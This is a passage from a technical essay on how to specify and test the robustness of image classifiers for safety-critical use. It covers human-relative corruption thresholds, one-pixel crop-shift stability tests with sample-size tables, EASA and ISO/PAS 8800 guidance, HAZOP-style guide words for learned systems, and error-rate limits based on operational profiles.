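Hu and colleagues used the CV-HAZOP checklist to choose which image changes to test. Of 50 changes in two software collections, 45 matched an entry in the checklist, and the team tested eight, including frost, blur, brightness and contrast. About 2,000 people viewed pictures for 200 milliseconds each and said whether each one showed a car. For frost, their accuracy stayed level up to a visual change of 0.84. For contrast, it stayed level up to 0.77, but their answers began to change at 0.28. People's answers can therefore also change while their accuracy stays level, although some of this is disagreement between people, since nobody saw both versions of a picture.

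None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements at 95% confidence, but that result is weaker than it sounds, because a network passed only if the upper confidence limit on its shortfall was zero or less. ResNet-50 scored 99.5% on the original pictures and lost 0.45 points under noise, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points for that difference. To pass, it would have had to score a full point higher on the noisy pictures than on the clean ones, which would put it above 100%. The sizes of the shortfalls are more informative. In accuracy, they were about half a point or less on ImageNet's pictures and up to 8 points on CIFAR-10.

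#### Applying it to shifts

The measure of visual change does not work for shifts. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) states that it covers only changes to pixel values and that geometric changes need another measure. There may be no ready-made replacement, because *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) found no image quality measure that tolerates shifts as people do.

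Even if an engineer measured the shift in pixels, both requirements would miss most flips. Accuracy hardly changes under a small shift, because flips from wrong to right labels offset flips from right to wrong. The requirement on C compares the network with itself under the mildest change, which for whole-pixel shifts is one pixel, and a one-pixel shift already causes most of the flips. DINOv2 kept 97.6% of its labels under random one-pixel shifts and 95.9% under shifts of up to nine pixels. Its shortfall would be only 1.7 points, although it changed 4.1% of its labels. If the allowed range were one pixel, both sides of the inequality would be equal and every network would pass.

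Comparing the network directly with people avoids this. Shen and colleagues do so with an index in which s_h(v) is the share of people's answers that stay the same at visual change v, and s_m(v) is the same share for the network:

$$\text{index} = 1 - \frac{\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\; s_h(v) - s_m(v)\big)\,dv}{\int_0^1 s_h(v)\,dv}$$

The index is 1 if the network is at least as consistent as people at every level of change, and a version for accuracy works the same way. With 7,718 participants and 14 kinds of corruption, Shen and colleagues found no network that fully matched people over the whole range in both accuracy and consistency, even though they tested the largest version of DINOv2. If the level of change, v, were the size of a crop shift, a network would score lower for changing its answer after a one-pixel shift, because people would hardly ever do so.

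#### Which people, and how long they look

If hazards are defined by what people tolerate, whether ObjectNet's rotated chair counts as one depends on how long people look at it. In Ollikka and colleagues' experiment, people named nearly all rotated objects correctly with unlimited time but did worse when they saw each picture for only 150 milliseconds. Hu and colleagues measured their threshold at 200 milliseconds, so it might exclude some rotations that people can recognize with more time, and a network's failures on them would not be counted. This is a serious objection to the definition.

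Hu and colleagues limit how long people can look at each picture to make the comparison fair to a network, which processes each picture once. That is sensible for comparing two visual systems, but a safety engineer should give people as much time as the person the machine replaces would have. A driver may get a glance, whereas a warehouse worker can look at a chair for several seconds.

ImageNet-V2 fits such a definition less well, because its photographs are not altered copies of the old ones. An engineer could compare the accuracy of people and networks on the old and new test sets, as Recht and colleagues did with nine students on the hardest CIFAR-10 pictures. The students did no worse on the new pictures, so the networks' drop on CIFAR-10 would count as a failure. People agree less about the new photographs in ImageNet-V2, so part of the networks' drop on that set would not count as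 a failure.

A human standard also sets no requirement for fog so thick that nobody can see the car. Hu and colleagues treat human performance as the minimum to expect, so an engineer still needs other requirements for conditions in which people fail.

### A limit on changed answers

A stability requirement leaves people out and limits how far the output may move when the input changes a little. In its strict form, it says that for every picture x and every altered copy x′,

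$$d(x, x') \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; |p(x) - p(x')| \le \varepsilon$$

where d measures the size of the change, p is the probability that the classifier gives to a class, and δ and ε are limits that the engineer chooses. For a classifier that outputs only a label, the condition on the right becomes f(x′) = f(x).

The choice of distance d determines which changes to an image count as small. Robustness tests usually compare images pixel by pixel, as Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) note in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. By that measure, shifting a photograph of a shirt with fine black and white stripes by one pixel is an enormous change, because black pixels become white and white pixels become black. An engineer concerned about camera movement should measure d in pixels of shift.

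No useful classifier can meet the strict form for every picture, because only a program that always gives the same label would pass. Suppose a wide panorama shows a golf ball at one end and a teapot at the other, and the crop slides between them one pixel at a time. A classifier that labels both objects correctly must change its answer at some one-pixel step. Dong and colleagues argue on similar grounds for measuring the share of small changes that cause an error, rather than asking whether any such change exists.

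A requirement for crop shifts could therefore read as follows. *For photographs drawn at random from the intended conditions, the probability that at least one of the eight neighbouring one-pixel crop shifts changes the label shall be below 1%, with 95% confidence.* The labels should be the groups of classes that the machine acts on.

The number of pictures needed depends on how many flips the test allows. If it allows k flips among n independent pictures, n must be large enough that

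$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, 0.01^{i}\, 0.99^{\,n-i} \le 0.05$$

| Flips allowed | Pictures needed | Chance that a network with a true rate of 0.5% passes | Chance that a network with a true rate of 0.2% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 76% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | 98% |

The test needs no labelled pictures and only nine runs of the network per picture. Nearly half of the networks that are five times better than the limit would fail the smallest version, but nearly all of them would pass with about 1,000 pictures. A stricter limit requires proportionally more pictures, so a limit of 0.1% requires at least 2,995 with no flips. The pictures must be independent, so a thousand frames from one video would not be suitable.

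DINOv2 would clearly fail this test. At the 6.6% rate that Shifman and Weiss measured, its prediction would change on about 20 of 299 pictures. Even with crop selection, its rate was 1.3%, which is above the limit. These rates are for 1,000 classes and would be lower for broader groups. An engineer could cite a proof for cyclic shifts instead of running a test, but no such proof covers the crop shifts that her camera produces.

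The same test works for rescaling if she enlarges each picture by 1% instead of moving it. It does not apply to ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet, because they contain new photographs rather than slightly changed versions of old ones.

Stability alone also does not show that a classifier is safe, since Singh and colleagues' exact methods gave consistent but mostly wrong answers on upside-down pictures. A stability requirement therefore needs a limit on errors.

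#### What regulators ask

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The guidance covers systems that assist people and systems that make decisions under human oversight. EASA's *MLEAP Project* (2023), a presentation to industry, describes robustness and generalisation as guarantees that a model should come with, and lists finding ways to demonstrate them as one of the three main challenges. After the second issue, EASA still said that finding efficient and practicable ways to show compliance needed further research. An engineer who proposes a figure such as 1% therefore has to justify it herself.

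In response to the European Union's AI Act, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for road vehicles, addresses dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs of AI components. A label that flips at the wrong moment would be such an output. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) criticises existing frameworks more broadly for recognising that robustness matters but not specifying how to find the full range of degraded conditions.

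### Guide words for data and networks

A stability test counts flips but does not show why they happen or what else to test. Engineers can use guide words to identify possible causes and further tests, applying them to the parts of a learned system as well as to light and lenses. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, developed this approach for an underwater robot that uses a camera and an object-detection network to find its dock.

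The analysis has three levels. The system level covers the user, the hardware and data transmission. The life-cycle level covers the steps of building the network, such as collecting and labelling data, preparing it and choosing settings. The innermost level covers the network's own layers. Problems in the lower two levels count as "latent hazards", because a wrong label in a training set cannot damage a robot until the robot acts on a wrong prediction.

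Some of the old guide words needed new meanings. "More" and "less" refer to amounts of data instead of water, and "part of" means an incomplete structure, definition or setting. Qi and colleagues also added words, including "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed", which means interference by an attacker. For example, "wrong" combined with labelling gives mislabelled pictures, which lead to low accuracy. The remedy is to check the labels.

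The entry closest to aliasing combines "wrong" with feature extraction. It lists loss of information from the picture as the consequence and an unsuitable setting in a pooling layer as the cause. The suggested remedies are to choose another type of pooling, of which Zhang's blurred max-pooling is an example, or to ask whether the network needs pooling at all. But the entry does not mention position, so an engineer who read it would have no particular reason to move the crop by one pixel.

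The method is likely to overlook subsampling for two reasons. In networks with more than about five layers, Qi and colleagues treat whole blocks of layers as single units, so the analysis leaves out the separate subsampling steps. They also let the team skip the innermost level if it has found and dealt with every hazard at the levels above.

The team can extend the method by choosing more specific parameters. The table gives five trial entries, which are not from Qi and colleagues' analysis.

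| Parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the sampling grid | Other than | The network keeps different positions of the same scene | Move the crop by one pixel and count flips |
| Resizing method | Other than | The deployed software shrinks pictures differently from the training software | Change the library and count flips |
| Typicality | Less | Pictures from the site resemble the training pictures less | Compare flip rates for the least and most typical pictures |
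| Selection frequency | Less | People agree less often that a picture shows its class | Have people judge old and new pictures in mixed grids |
| Poses in the training pictures | Part of | The chairs are nearly all upright | Photograph chairs on their backs |

The entry for selection frequency applies to ImageNet-V2 without using a physical quantity. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that lower selection frequency accounts for most of the drop in accuracy. An engineer can measure selection frequency at her own site, but she must pay people to review the images.

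All five entries are largely hindsight. They name the sampling grid and selection frequency because years of research had already shown that these matter, and a weakness nobody has found yet will probably be missing from the table. Guiochet made the same point about the choice of parameters in ordinary HAZOP, and Qi and colleagues add that different experts may use different guide words for the same cause.

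Applying a guide word takes less knowledge than explaining a failure. A team that lists every operation between the lens and the label, including "keep every second position", can ask what would happen if that operation started one position later, and test it without knowing about aliasing. The table of entries gives no failure rates, however. Qi and colleagues sketch a network of probabilities to connect the three levels, but its numbers are illustrative, and they leave its practical use as an open problem.

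### A limit on errors, with no cause named

A limit on the error rate makes no attempt to say what goes wrong. Dong and colleagues use the probability of misclassification per random input,

$$\lambda = \Pr_{x \sim \mathrm{OP}}\big[f(x) \neq y(x)\big]$$

where y(x) is the correct label of picture x and OP is the operational profile, a description of how often the machine will encounter each kind of input. The requirement is that λ stay below a stated value. To choose the value, Dong and colleagues begin with the harm that the whole machine could do and work backwards through a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident.

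*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) gives an aviation example in which a learned component has to detect a certain sign while an aircraft taxis, and the average probability of missing it must be below 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation. The limit applies after software has combined several detections, so a few misses need not cause a failure. Showing that the limit is met by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 15,000 independent taxi operations with no missed signs.

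A limit on λ directly covers the kind of errors found with ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. If the classifier makes more mistakes on photographs from the site, a random sample of them shows the increase, whether the cause is clutter, rotation or something unidentified. The limit covers small shifts less well. If the profile includes a shaking camera, λ reflects the wrong answers caused by the shaking, but a network whose answers keep changing can have the same λ as one that is always wrong about the same few scenes.

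Errors in labels can limit how strict a requirement an engineer can check. For example, too many of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong for anyone to verify an error rate of 1% against them. The engineer needs carefully checked labels, which are easier to get at a site with a few broad classes.

The weak point of this approach is the profile. A sample taken in June gives little information about December, and it may miss a rare but dangerous condition. If one picture in 1,000 shows dense fog, a sample of 299 has about a one-in-four chance of including any, so a classifier that always failed in fog could easily pass. An engineer can reduce this risk by setting separate limits for the conditions that worry her and deliberately sampling each one. To do this she needs a list of physical deviations, which is a good reason to keep CV-HAZOP even though it is incomplete. She also has to repeat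 the test to detect changes over time.

### Unstable answers as a warning sign

Labelled photographs from a site are expensive, so it would help to know which pictures a model is most likely to get wrong, and unstable answers are one clue. Rosenfeld and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL the NaturalBench questions and counted an answer as visually stable if none of their alterations changed it. The model was right 78.7% of the time overall and 88% of the time when its answer was stable. Their paper gives the share of stable answers as 64% in one place and 71% in another, which puts accuracy on the unstable ones at about 62% or 56%. Most of these questions have only two possible answers, so this is not far above guessing.

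Stability in one model can help predict mistakes in another. Rosenfeld and colleagues recorded which questions were stable for small open models and trained a simple classifier on that record to predict when Gemini 2.0 Flash would be right. With the threshold set so that 92% of the answers it selected were correct, the classifier found 40% of Gemini's correct answers, compared with 21% using Gemini's own confidence at the same precision. The alterations included rotations and printed text as well as shifts, so the result does not show how useful shifts would be alone. Stability was also strongly correlated with confidence (0.76), so it partly reflects how unsure the model was.

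The best evidence for image classifiers comes from photographs of photographs. Wei and colleagues tested 44 classifiers on two existing collections of pictures that other researchers had displayed on a screen or printed and then photographed again under many conditions. For each picture a classifier got right in its original form, they applied nine kinds of synthetic corruption at two strengths and averaged the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. They then ranked the pictures by this average and checked how many of the failures on the rephotographed versions were among the 20% with the lowest averages.

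| Ranking method | Failures found, mild screen conditions | Failures found, mild print conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Response to synthetic corruption | 67% | 45% |
| Response to geometric and brightness changes | 60% | 37% |
| Confidence on the original picture | 58% | 36% |

Choosing pictures at random would find 20%. Confidence on the original picture accounts for most of the improvement over that, and corruption adds 9 points under both conditions. The extra information is specific to each picture. When Wei and colleagues gave each picture the score of another picture from the same class, the ranking became little better than chance.

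The method works only under moderately difficult conditions. On the most extreme print photographs, the ranking was close to chance. The set of changes that included geometric ones was also less useful than the set of corruptions, though the two sets differ in strength as well as in kind. Pictures whose labels flip under a one-pixel shift may therefore not be the best ones to test first.

She also has to keep this search separate from her measurement of the error rate. Dong and colleagues distinguish testing that aims to find as many failures as possible from testing that estimates how often failures occur. If the riskiest 20% of pictures contain 67% of the failures, a classifier that fails on 5% of all pictures would fail on about 17% of the riskiest ones.
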